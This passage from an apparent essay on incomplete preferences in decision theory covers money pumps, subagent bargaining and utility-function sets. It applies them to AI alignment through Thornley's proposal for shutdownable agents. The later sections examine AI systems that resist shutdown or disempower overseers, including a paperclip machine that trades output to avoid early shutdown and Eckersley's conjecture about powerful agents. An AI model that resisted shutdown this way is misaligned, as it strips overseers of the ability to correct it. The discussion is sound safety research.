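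The veto's protection depends on the thresholds. In Cederborg's case, suppose being spared is worth 1 to each member of the minority and being harmed is worth 0. If their thresholds are 0.9, they all accept up to a 10% chance of the harm. Suppose sparing them is worth 0.99 to each member of the majority and harming them is worth 1. If even one member of the majority has a threshold of 0.995, that person accepts only lotteries with at least a 50% chance of the harm, and no lottery satisfies everyone.

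Anyone can therefore block an agreement by demanding too much, and people have a reason to exaggerate what they need. Choo and colleagues leave such strategic behaviour aside. If the machine does nothing when agreement fails, the veto also favours people who are content with things as they are. And when many lotteries are acceptable to everyone, the machine cannot learn from people's answers which one is best.

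## Must the ranking cover every pair of options?

Adding utilities and counting majorities both require that each person can compare any two options. This requirement, called the completeness axiom, is harder to accept for whole futures than for everyday choices. In one future, people might live to 150 in a single global culture, and in another, they might live to 90 in hundreds of different cultures. Someone could think hard about both, prefer neither, and still deny that they are equally good.

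### A small improvement that settles nothing

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), discusses a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Suppose a woman is offered both jobs and, after weeks of thought, prefers neither. The law firm then adds $1,000 to its offer. She prefers the new offer to the original one, so if she had been indifferent between the original jobs, by transitivity she would now prefer the law job to the clarinet job. But she is as torn as before, so she was not indifferent. The two jobs are incomparable for her, or, as decision theorists also say, she has a preferential gap between them.

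Elliott Thornley illustrates the small-improvement argument with two cases in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may stay torn if the egg comes with a dollar. A small improvement may not close this gap in her preferences, though a large enough sum probably would.

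We can't detect a gap from a single choice, because the woman has to take one of the jobs whether she prefers one, is indifferent or finds them incomparable. Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that relabelling every case of indifference as a gap wouldn't make someone who satisfies all the axioms any easier to exploit. The difference between gaps and indifference matters in practice only because gaps remain when the options change slightly.

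Gaps can also appear between a lottery and a sure thing. In an example Gustafsson takes from Robert Aumann, a person prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. She may have no preference across a range of probabilities in between, instead of being indifferent at a single probability. The construction of a utility function needs that single point of indifference. If a person prefers a gamble between the best and worst futures to future B when the chance of the best is above 80%, prefers B when it is below 60%, and can't compare them in between, no single number is her utility for B.

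### Four explanations of being torn

Philosophers disagree about why people can remain torn between two options after one is slightly improved. Joseph Raz thought that some values have no common measure. On his view, a life in music and a life in law are good in different ways, neither is better, and they aren't equally good. Reason therefore permits the woman to choose either.

Ruth Chang argues that the jobs are comparable. She considers a series of clarinet jobs that starts with a hopeless one and improves in tiny steps up to the real offer. The law job is clearly better than the hopeless one. If a tiny improvement can never make two comparable jobs incomparable, the law job is comparable with every job in the series, including the real offer. Since the law job is neither better nor worse than that offer, nor equally good, Chang concludes that there must be a fourth way for two things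 to compare, which she calls being on a par.

However, arguments that proceed by tiny steps are unreliable. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing all of them does. John Broome and others therefore suggest that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. On this view, the law job is definitely better with a large enough bonus and definitely worse with a large enough pay cut, but in between there is no fact about whether it is better or worse.

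The remaining explanation is ignorance, since the woman may have a definite ranking that she hasn't discovered. If she is very unsure how much she would enjoy each life, $1,000 is too little to remove her doubt.

Completeness fails if Raz or Chang is right, because neither job is then at least as good as the other. If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise may give a complete ranking, but nothing determines which of these rankings is hers. If she is ignorant, completeness may hold. The small-improvement test gives the same result in all four cases, but the correct explanation matters for a machine that serves her, because there is an answer to find only if she is ignorant. If she had spent years in both careers and was still torn, ignorance would be a less plausible explanation.

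### The simple money pump

Many theorists think gaps are irrational, whatever explains them, because they leave a person open to exploitation. Chang described the simplest version of the argument in 1997. The woman prefers the law job (A) to the same job with $1,000 less (A−), but she can't compare the clarinet job (B) with either.

She has an offer of A. A recruiter proposes to swap it for B, and since she doesn't prefer A to B, she may agree. The recruiter then proposes to swap B for A−. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may agree again. She now has the law job with $1,000 less, although she could have kept the original offer.

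This is weaker than the money pump against circular preferences, in which the victim wants each trade. Here, the woman could refuse either exchange without acting against any preference. The recruiter may swap one job for another and make nothing, so Gustafsson considers this an implausible way to exploit anyone.

### Gustafsson's longer pump

Gustafsson nevertheless argues that the woman should refuse the first exchange. If she knows both proposals in advance, accepting both is irrational, because she pays for something she could have kept for free. At least one of the two choices must then be irrational, since otherwise nothing would steer her away from making both. It can't be the second, because A is no longer available by then and she doesn't prefer B to A−, so it must be the first. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what she will do later, so the first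 exchange is irrational even if she would refuse the second.

A woman who follows this advice keeps A and escapes the simple pump, but her caution makes her vulnerable to a longer one. In this pump, the recruiter has four proposals, all of which she knows in advance, and he makes each one only if she has refused the earlier ones. If she refuses all four, she keeps A.

| Proposal | If she accepts | Where she may end up if she refuses |
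|---|---|---|
| 1 | A less $1,000 | A less $2,000, or B |
| 2 | A less $2,000 | B |
| 3 | B | A, or B less $1,000 |
| 4 | B less $1,000 | A |

She works backwards from the end. At the fourth proposal, she can't compare the options and might choose either. If she refuses the third, she therefore risks getting B less $1,000 instead of B, with no chance of anything she prefers to B, so the cautious choice is to accept B. At the second proposal, she is in effect choosing between A less $2,000 and B. If her gap is wide enough, she can't compare these either and might choose either one. Refusing the first proposal therefore risks losing $2,000 instead of $1,000, with no chance of anything she prefers to A less $1,000. She accepts the first proposal and pays $1,000 for a job she already had.

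The argument assumes that if two options remain unranked when one is made slightly worse, they also remain unranked when the other is made slightly worse instead. It also relies on a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, on which only the options still open to a person affect what it is rational for her to choose. Gustafsson doesn't think it matters that nobody is likely to meet such a recruiter, because he holds that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force someone into an irrational choice in even one possible situation.

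Gustafsson's conclusion doesn't require anyone to have a ranking of all possible futures in her head. He compares a person with a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum on request. On this view, a person's ranking has a gap only if she would still rank neither of two futures at least as high as the other after comparing them. Many of the comparisons missing from her ranking of complete futures may therefore be ones she hasn't made yet, rather than gaps.

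### Never take less than what you turned down

Thornley replies that the woman can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. If she exchanges A for B, she refuses A−, because she has turned down A. She doesn't prefer A− to B, so refusing it goes against none of her preferences. The policy also protects her from the longer pump. After refusing A less $1,000, she must refuse A less $2,000. If she also refuses B, she must refuse B less $1,000. She ends up with A or B and pays nothing.

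The policy never forces her to act against a preference if she foresees the proposals and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it rules out an option Y because she turned down something better, X, and the only other option left is Z, which she likes less than Y. By transitivity she also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. If she had foreseen this, she would have taken X when she had the chance.

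AI safety researchers have often claimed that theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. Thornley goes through the theorems they cite and finds none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem derive expected utility from axioms and aren't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, restrict beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments, by contrast, rest on assumptions about how an agent chooses, which someone can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences,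 although his argument against circular preferences still does.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's idea into a general rule. At each choice, the agent considers whole plans for the decisions ahead and discards any plan that is worse than another one available. It may then choose any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof covers decisions of any finite size, including ones that depend on chance events, as long as the agent's preferences stay the same. It doesn't require full transitivity, only that a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, never ends with one strictly better than the first.

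### Whether the past should count

Gustafsson had already considered a policy similar to Thornley's, in which a person sticks to a plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He agrees that this policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. Suppose the woman has given up A for B and must now choose between B and A−, and she doesn't prefer B to A−. She had a reason to avoid A− while she could still have A, but she can no longer have A, and letting that lost option influence her now would mean caring about a sunk cost.

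The policy does make choices depend on history. Suppose two women have identical preferences and both face a choice between B and A−, but only one has turned down A. Under Thornley's policy, the one who turned down A must choose B, while the other may choose either. A machine that observed only this choice, many times, might infer that the first woman prefers B to A− and that the second doesn't. To learn their preferences correctly, it would also need data on which options each had turned down.

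Gustafsson's principle is less compelling if the outcomes are complete futures. Taking the law job with $1,000 less after giving up the full offer for nothing is a different history from taking it when it was the only offer. A person who hates being made a fool of may rank the first history lower, just as someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend cares about more than how things end up. Gustafsson replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and he thinks it is irrational to mind being exploited for its own sake. He acknowledges that this goes beyond purely formal decision theory, because it restricts what people may care about. Someone who rejects that restriction can reject his argument without being inconsistent.

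This dispute may matter less for predictions about machines. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks what a capable machine will do. If a machine follows the policy and so avoids losses, the prediction holds even if rationality would have permitted something else.

### Acting as if the ranking were complete

Another objection is that an agent with such a policy gradually comes to behave as if it had no gaps. Once the woman has turned down A for B, she will always choose B over A−, as if she preferred it. Each new choice could add another fixed comparison. When a reader raised this in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a post about incomplete preferences, Thornley agreed that the agent moves in this direction, but thought that filling every gap might take a very long time or never happen.

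Petersen distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

No complete ranking would predict all the choices of an agent whose preferences have gaps. Suppose the woman can choose the law job, the same job with a bonus, or the clarinet job. She never takes the plain law job, but she might take either of the others. A complete ranking could explain this if it treated her as indifferent between the law job with a bonus and the clarinet job. It would then predict that, if we offered her those two jobs and the clarinet job with a bonus, she would always choose the clarinet job with a bonus. In fact, she might still take the law job with its bonus.

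Petersen also proved limits on how far the agent's gaps can close when unforeseen options appear. No gaps close if the new choices contain only options that were already available, but some may close if they contain new options. For example, a woman who chose the clarinet job over the law job and then unexpectedly receives an offer of the law job with $1,000 less pay will always refuse it. But if we group jobs so that she can compare any two in the same group and none in different groups, the best job in each group always remains a permissible choice, so she may come to ignore badly paid law jobs but never the best-paid one. For agents that know which choices may lie ahead, Petersen relies on the argument about permissible choices and offers no separate proof.

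Thornley hopes to build AI systems that accept being shut down because they have no preference between histories in which someone presses the off-button at different times. Such a system should never spend resources to influence the button. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that under Petersen's rule the system might pick a plan at the start, perhaps one in which nobody presses the button, and then act to protect that plan. Safety depends on what the system does, even if it could permissibly have chosen otherwise. Petersen agreed that the rule alone does not make a system safe to shut down and said that other parts of Thornley's proposal must do that.

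### A committee that learns to bargain

Wentworth had earlier proposed a different way to understand gaps, which treats an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over trades. The woman might contain one subagent that cares about income and another that cares about music. The first would veto exchanging the law job for the clarinet job, and the second would veto the reverse. She keeps whichever job she has, so the simple money pump never starts. Wentworth thought this described financial markets well, since their traders leave no easy profits but don't jointly maximise any one utility function.

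However, vetoes can block a series of exchanges that would leave someone better off. Suppose the woman has the law job and could exchange it for the clarinet job, then exchange that for the law job with an extra $1,000. Her committee vetoes the first exchange, so she misses the $1,000.

Wentworth later changed his mind and credited an argument by Nate Soares, another alignment researcher. Soares argued that the subagents would gain by bargaining away some of their vetoes, until the committee acted on a single utility function. He recounts their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and David Lorell explain the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* with an example in which they share a pizza.

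| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility for David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree that John will allow the first trade and David the second. Together they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, and cheese, which covers every pair.

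Suppose David and John start with mushroom on half the evenings and can exchange it only for anchovy. On the other evenings, they start with anchovy and can exchange it only for pepperoni. With vetoes, David's average utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up their vetoes, they still eat anchovy half the time, but eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

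If they start with anchovy on three evenings out of four, the same deal would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would lose anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when the two sign the contract. Suppose John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third. The expected share of anchovy evenings stays at three quarters, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on the rest. David's expected average rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

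Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case in which an agent prefers one state to another and can't compare a third state with either. They argue that the agent can always fill in the gaps in its preferences at random so that some probability moves from a worse state to a better one. An agent that keeps doing this ends up with a utility function over states. They conclude that gaps can't serve as a safety measure unless someone finds a way around the argument.

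The argument that subagents would sign a contract to complete their ranking is a sketch with acknowledged weak points. The subagents ignore future trades when they decide whether to veto an exchange, but consider them when they sign the contract. They must also agree on which trades are likely. Finally, the contract completes only a ranking of states, which is not enough to rank lotteries.

Thornley replied that the problem lies in the veto rule. An agent that foresees that it can trade A for B and then B for an improved A will not stay with A. It gets the benefit of the contract without closing the gap in its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades will come. When someone offers anchovy for mushroom, John and David don't know whether they will be able to trade the anchovy for pepperoni later. Thornley responded by treating the choice to accept B as a lottery.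 If there is a 50% chance of a later offer of improved A, and the agent would accept it with probability p, then accepting B gives the agent improved A with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with A, or find the two incomparable, and either way it does not choose something worse than an available alternative.

Closing a gap in its preferences doesn't always help an agent that can't look ahead. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and there are two equally likely cases. In one, choosing B would lead to an improved A. In the other, choosing A would lead to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. Committing to always choose A, or always choose B, therefore doesn't change the probability of missing an improvement. The agent can gain from a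 commitment only if it has some reason to expect one opportunity more than the other.

But Thornley concedes that an agent may have little reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, which he calls a serious limitation of his safety proposal. An agent that prefers x to y will usually resist a change that would make it prefer y, because it would then choose the option it now considers worse. If it has a gap between x and y, acquiring a preference for x would lead it to choose x, which it doesn't object to now. Gaps may therefore be unstable in a machine that can change its own preferences, even if nobody can exploit them.

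### From exploitation to human preferences

None of this shows whether people's rankings are complete. Even if Gustafsson is right that a woman who can't compare the two careers is irrational, she may still be unable to compare them, since people often have preferences that decision theorists call irrational. Thornley could also be right that such a gap is harmless without her having one. Someone who never loses money to a recruiter may have a complete ranking, or may have gaps and a good policy for dealing with them, and someone who does lose money may just have been tired or misinformed.

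The best evidence for gaps in the ranking is still that people stay torn when one option improves slightly, though ignorance can explain at least some of those cases. A machine would have to investigate each case separately, by questioning the person patiently and keeping a record of what they had turned down. It couldn't use a money-pump argument to settle what the person prefers. The woman can escape the pump by coming to prefer the law job, coming to prefer the clarinet job, or becoming truly indifferent, and the argument gives her no reason to choose one of these over another.

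A machine that acts for her might still benefit from ranking the options she has left unranked. Its new ranking would then depend on the trades it expected. In the pizza example, the chance that David gave up his veto fell from certainty to one third when anchovy turned up more often, although neither man's tastes had changed. If the machine ranked the woman's career options in the same way, it could steer her towards law because of the offers it expected, even though she had never preferred law to music.

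## Acting on a partial ranking

A machine that respects the gaps in a person's ranking can't represent that ranking with a single utility function, because assigning one number to each future puts every pair of futures in order. It needs another way to represent her preferences, and a rule for choosing when she prefers none of the available options to all the others.

### A set of utility functions

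In an earlier example, a person couldn't compare future B with a gamble between the best future, A, and the worst, C, when the chance of A was between 60% and 80%. We can't describe her preferences with a single utility for B, but we can use the set of all utility functions that give A the value 1, C the value 0, and B a value from 0.6 to 0.8. She finds one lottery at least as good as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

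The two extremes are u₁, which puts B at 0.6, and u₂, which puts it at 0.8. A reform with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C has an expected utility of 0.9 under both, so both rank it above B. A reform with a 70% chance of A has an expected utility of 0.7, which is higher than B's under u₁ but lower under u₂, so she has no preference between it and B. Raising the chance of A to 71% doesn't change this, which is why a small improvement can leave her as torn as before.

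Robert Aumann studied rankings like this in 1962. He showed that a single function can give a higher number to whichever lottery a person prefers, but the function also ranks pairs that she doesn't. A set of functions avoids this. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, gave the general theorem, and the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had proved a version in 1998. For a finite list of outcomes, there is a set U of utility functions such that

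p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

if and only if the ranking satisfies transitivity, independence, a slightly stronger form of continuity, and the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Completeness is the special case in which one function is enough.

Different sets can represent the same ranking. The ranking stays the same if we rescale any function in the set, add a constant to it, or include weighted averages of functions already there. If u₁ and u₂ both favour p over q, so does every weighted average of the two. This is why the two extremes, 0.6 and 0.8, can stand in for the whole range.

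A machine might also use a set of utility functions because it doesn't know enough about a person's preferences. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) point out in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that a person may be truly indecisive, or may have a complete ranking that others have only partly identified. If the machine just lacks information, it can gather evidence, give each function a probability and average over them, as the robot in an assistance game does. If the person is indecisive, no function in the set is the right one, and averaging them would produce a complete ranking that she doesn't have.

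### When no option is best

Suppose two functions describe the ranking of the woman torn between law and the clarinet. One puts more weight on income and the other on music. She now has a third offer, from a music shop.

| | Law | Clarinet | Music shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (income) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| u₂ (music) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Statisticians have two rules for cases like this. Maximality permits any option that no other option beats, where one option beats another if it is at least as good under every function and better under at least one. This rule permits all three jobs. E-admissibility permits only options that are best under some function in the set, which excludes the shop. Adding weighted averages of the functions to the set would still exclude it. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, law scores w and the clarinet scores 1 − w, so one of them always scores at least 0.5, which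 is more than the shop scores.

Excluding the shop seems right, because a coin toss between law and the clarinet is worth 0.5 under both functions, which is more than the shop is worth under either. If the coin toss is available, maximality excludes the shop too.

But E-admissibility can go wrong if the machine checks too few functions. Suppose the third offer is to manage an orchestra, which is worth 0.6 under both u₁ and u₂. The job is not best under either function, so a machine that checked only those two would rule out a good compromise. It is best under their equal average, by 0.6 to 0.5. Adding averages to the set never changes how she compares two options, but it can change what the machine may choose, so designers who use this rule should include them.

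Under either rule, the machine can shortlist options from one batch, add the shortlist to the next batch and choose again. It ends up with the same permissible options as if it had considered all the options together. If several options remain, the machine could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random, treat the options as equally good, search for something clearly better, or do research that might break the tie. Eckersley (2019) lists these responses in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* and considers none of them ideal.

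Asking the woman makes sense when the choice is about her career, because it is her life, even though her answer won't reveal a hidden preference. It makes less sense for thousands of small decisions a day. Picking at random is harmless in a single choice, but over a series of choices the machine must also keep track of what it has turned down, to avoid the simple money pump.

### The box with the extra dollar

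Requiring a set of functions to agree unanimously can conflict with another reasonable way to think about uncertain choices. The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced the standard puzzle in *Take the sugar* (2010). Consider again the person torn between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album, who would stay torn if a dollar were added to either. A fair coin toss has decided which prize goes in which of two boxes, and she hasn't seen the result. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box, and she may take one box home.

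| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Right box | Album | Egg |

Suppose one of her functions assigns 10 to the egg and 4 to the album, the other assigns 4 to the egg and 10 to the album, and the dollar adds 0.1 under both. The left box then has an expected utility of (10.1 + 4.1)/2 = 7.1 under both functions, and the right box has 7. The left box ranks higher under both functions, so she should take it.

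Now suppose she could look. If the coin landed heads, she would be choosing between the egg with a dollar and the album. If it landed tails, the choice would be between the album with a dollar and the egg. She would have no preference in either case. Some philosophers conclude that she may take either box now, since she already knows that she would not favour the left one if she were better informed.

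*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues that we should compare lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are incomparable. One lottery dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it gives a higher chance. Both boxes give a 50% chance of something at least as good as the egg and a 50% chance of something at least as good as the album. Only the left box gives any chance of something at least as good as the egg with a dollar, so it dominates.

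The von Neumann–Morgenstern framework gives the same answer. Before the dollar went in, both boxes were the same lottery, an even chance of the egg or the album, and the dollar improves both prizes in the left box. Someone who denies that the left box is better has to hold that it matters which prize goes with heads, as well as how likely each prize is. This is hard to reconcile with how she would do over time. If she faced a thousand such pairs of boxes, always taking the left one would bring her about 500 eggs, about 500 albums and $1,000, while always taking the right one would bring her about as many eggs and albums but no money.

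*Hard Choices Made Harder*, however, starts from Hare's puzzle and shows that no decision theory for people with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that are each plausible on their own. A machine that follows the set of functions has to give up the principle that if an agent would have no preference whatever it learned, it has none now.

It also loses the guarantee, which held in the off-switch game, that free information never lowers expected utility. Both choice rules permit the machine to look in the boxes first and then pick at random. If it does, it gets the dollar only half the time, and its expected utility falls from 7.1 to 7.05 under every function. The machine can avoid this loss by deciding on the left box before it looks and then keeping to that decision.

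### People who have to answer anyway

People who compare two answers from a language model usually have to choose one, even when they find them incomparable. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon examine how this affects a robot's reason to defer to a person.

They add a learning stage to the off-switch game. The person first sends the robot her choices between pairs of alternatives, which it uses to estimate her utilities. The robot then proposes an act to replace the status quo and has the same three options as before.

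She has two utility functions and always picks an option that both favour. When they conflict and she has to answer anyway, she gives one function a weight w and the other 1 − w, and picks the option with the higher total. But the weight is not quite the same each time. It varies around her usual weight t with a standard deviation of about τ = √(t(1 − t)/s), where s measures how steady she is. If x is better than y by d₁ under one function and by d₂ under the other, then for a fairly steady person

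P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ((t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|)),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, and the law job is better than the clarinet job by 1 for income and worse by 0.9 for music. The top of the fraction is 0.05 and the bottom is 0.19, so she picks the law job about 60% of the time. If the law job were better for both, she would pick it almost every time.

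If a person has two utility functions, a robot that assumes she has only one treats her reversals as mistakes. The formula for her choices is almost the same as a standard one for people who choose noisily, except that the noise grows when her two functions conflict. As in the off-switch game, the robot has less reason to wait for a person's decision if she seems to make mistakes. If the robot is also certain of its estimate of her utilities, it never defers. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in which an ordinary noisy chooser sent the robot 30 choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never deferred to her, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

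The proposed repair is to let people answer that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utility functions at once. In one demonstration, 100 such answers about 60 options were enough to recover the shape of two hidden functions. The robot then ranks one action above another only if it dominates the other across the functions. If the person is rational, no action beats deferring to her, even when the robot is certain about her utilities. If she makes real mistakes, some action always beats deferring when the robot is certain, but the result depends on the case when it is uncertain.

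This restores less than it may seem to, because an action that nothing beats need not be the best one. Suppose the proposed act is better under one function and the status quo is better under the other. In the model, she keeps the status quo unless the new act is better, so deferring to her leads to the status quo. The proposed act is incomparable with the status quo, so a robot that follows dominance may act without her. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a robot in this position takes no action, but designers would have to add this as a further rule.

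The problem is also harder to notice in someone who settles every conflict with the same weight. She never contradicts herself, so the robot has no evidence of mistakes and learns a complete ranking that isn't hers.

### Many people with gaps

Harsanyi's theorem about adding utilities assumed complete rankings. Danan and colleagues extended it to people and planners whose rankings have gaps. They use the Pareto principle without its clause about strict preferences. Under a technical condition that holds, for example, when finitely many functions describe each person, the principle is satisfied exactly when every function u₀ in the planner's set has the form

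u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + constant,

where each uᵢ comes from person i's set and no weight θ is negative. The weights can differ from one combination of functions to another. A planner might count Ann three times as much as Ben when using one of Ben's functions, and a third as much when using another.

The theorem restricts which functions a planner may use, but the planner can still ignore almost any of the functions people have. Suppose the town can build a park or a library, or leave a site empty. Ann and Ben are both torn between the park and the library, and each has the same two functions. One gives the park 3 and the library 1, the other gives the park 1 and the library 3, and both give the empty site 0. The planner may discard the function that favours the library, add up Ann's and Ben's remaining scores, and conclude that the park is better by 6 to 2. This contradicts nobody's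 preference, but the planner now ranks the park above the library, although neither Ann nor Ben does.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prevent this with a mirror image of the Pareto principle. If nobody finds p at least as good as q, the planner must not either. For example, some people may prefer policy A to policy B while the rest can't compare them. The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply, but nobody finds B at least as good as A, so the planner must not either.

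Provided there are two outcomes that everyone's functions rank in the same order, this principle holds exactly when, for every combination of one function uᵢ from each person's set, the planner's set contains some function

u₀ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + constant,

with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The sum is the same as before, but now no combination may go unused. If we pick the function that favours the library for both Ann and Ben, the planner must have a function that favours it too. The planner therefore has to stay torn.

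The mirror-image principle alone permits the opposite kind of neglect, because a planner could comply with it while adding so many functions of its own that it never ranked anything, not even the park above the empty site. If the planner follows both principles and everyone has the same set of functions, the planner must have that set too, apart from differences of scale.

But both theorems allow someone's weight to be zero, so a planner that copied Ann's ranking and ignored Ben would satisfy both principles. To rule this out, we need to restore the clause about strict preferences.

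A planner's ranking can also have gaps when the people's rankings don't, and this helps when comparing one person's gains with another's is difficult. In the earlier example about farms and forest, suppose the planner knows only that Ann's weight should be between one and three times Ben's. The mixture of farms and forest beats the forest throughout that range, so the planner can rule out the forest without knowing the exact weights. It can't yet rank the farms against the mixture, because the mixture wins at equal weights and the farms win at three to one.

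### Populations that resist ranking

Even a planner with exact weights may need gaps to compare populations of different sizes, which Harsanyi's theorem left open. Eckersley works from results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them involves four populations:

- Population 1 has a million people with excellent lives.
- Population 2 has the same million, each slightly better off, and a vast number of others whose lives are barely worth living.
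- Population 3 has as many people as population 2, all equally well off, with lives slightly better than barely worth living.
- Population 4 is the same size as population 3, and everyone in it is a little better off, though their lives are still only just good.

Population 2 seems at least as good as population 1, because everyone already there gains and the added lives are worth living. Population 3 seems at least as good as population 2 if the added group is large enough, because a vast number of people gain and the inequality disappears. Population 4 is better than population 3, because everyone in it is better off. But many people also think population 1 is at least as good as population 4, however many barely good lives population 4 contains. These four judgements form a cycle, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all.

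Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons must stay open to break the circle. If we leave open only how population 1 compares with population 4, the other three judgements still imply, by transitivity, that population 4 is better.

A second theorem covers a machine that assumes one complete ranking is correct and assigns a probability to each candidate. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. With a circle of n judgements, at least one must be 1/n or more. If a neural network learns from people's answers to give each population a single score, its scores must still violate at least one of the judgements, whatever answers it was trained on.

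Someone can avoid the conclusions of both theorems by rejecting a judgement they rely on. Some philosophers accept that population 4 is better than population 1, which makes a complete ranking possible. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into a machine while people disagree so much about it. This disagreement is a reason for caution about high-stakes decisions, though the theorems don't identify which comparisons to leave open.

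Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. A companion conjecture is that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless those others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has a proof, and the exception in the second is large, because people who can switch a machine off threaten nearly any objective it might have. If every function in the machine's set favours staying on, the machine firmly prefers to stay on, even if its ranking of other outcomes has many gaps.

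### Gaps in the machine's own preferences

Elliott Thornley proposes putting a gap there. The gap in the woman's ranking of careers is a fact about her, which a machine should learn and respect. Thornley's gaps are in the machine's own ranking. Its designers choose them for safety, and they needn't match anyone's preferences. Most people care about when their machine switches off, so a machine of this kind would, by design, fail Worley's test of alignment.

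*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training machines to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the machine, from the start until someone shuts it down. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so a machine prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

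A large enough bonus would settle the woman's choice of career, but no improvement to a longer life, however large, should make the machine prefer it to a shorter one. A machine with complete preferences can't meet this requirement, because even if it were indifferent between a short life and a long one, the slightest improvement to the long one would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

In practice, a machine is never sure how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over how long it runs. Suppose a badly trained machine cares only about making paperclips. It can let people shut it down, or give up making one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

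| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

A machine that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley wants the machine to compare resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting whether shutdown comes early or late, so the machine should allow it. Thornley calls this disposition neutrality, since the machine never gives up paperclips to change how long it is likely to run.

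The gaps alone don't guarantee neutrality. If a set of utility functions represented the machine's preferences, some would assign much higher utility to a longer life and rank resisting shutdown above allowing it, while others would rank allowing it higher, so the machine could do either. Thornley therefore adds the condition that an agent with no preference between several prizes won't sacrifice anything to change its chances of getting each one. For example, someone with no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin. Thornley argues that ordinary training should discourage such bribes because they waste the user's money.

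This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption about how machines will turn out. The argument also requires that, at any given length, resisting shutdown always leaves the machine worse off. If resisting left it no worse off, neutrality would not rule it out.

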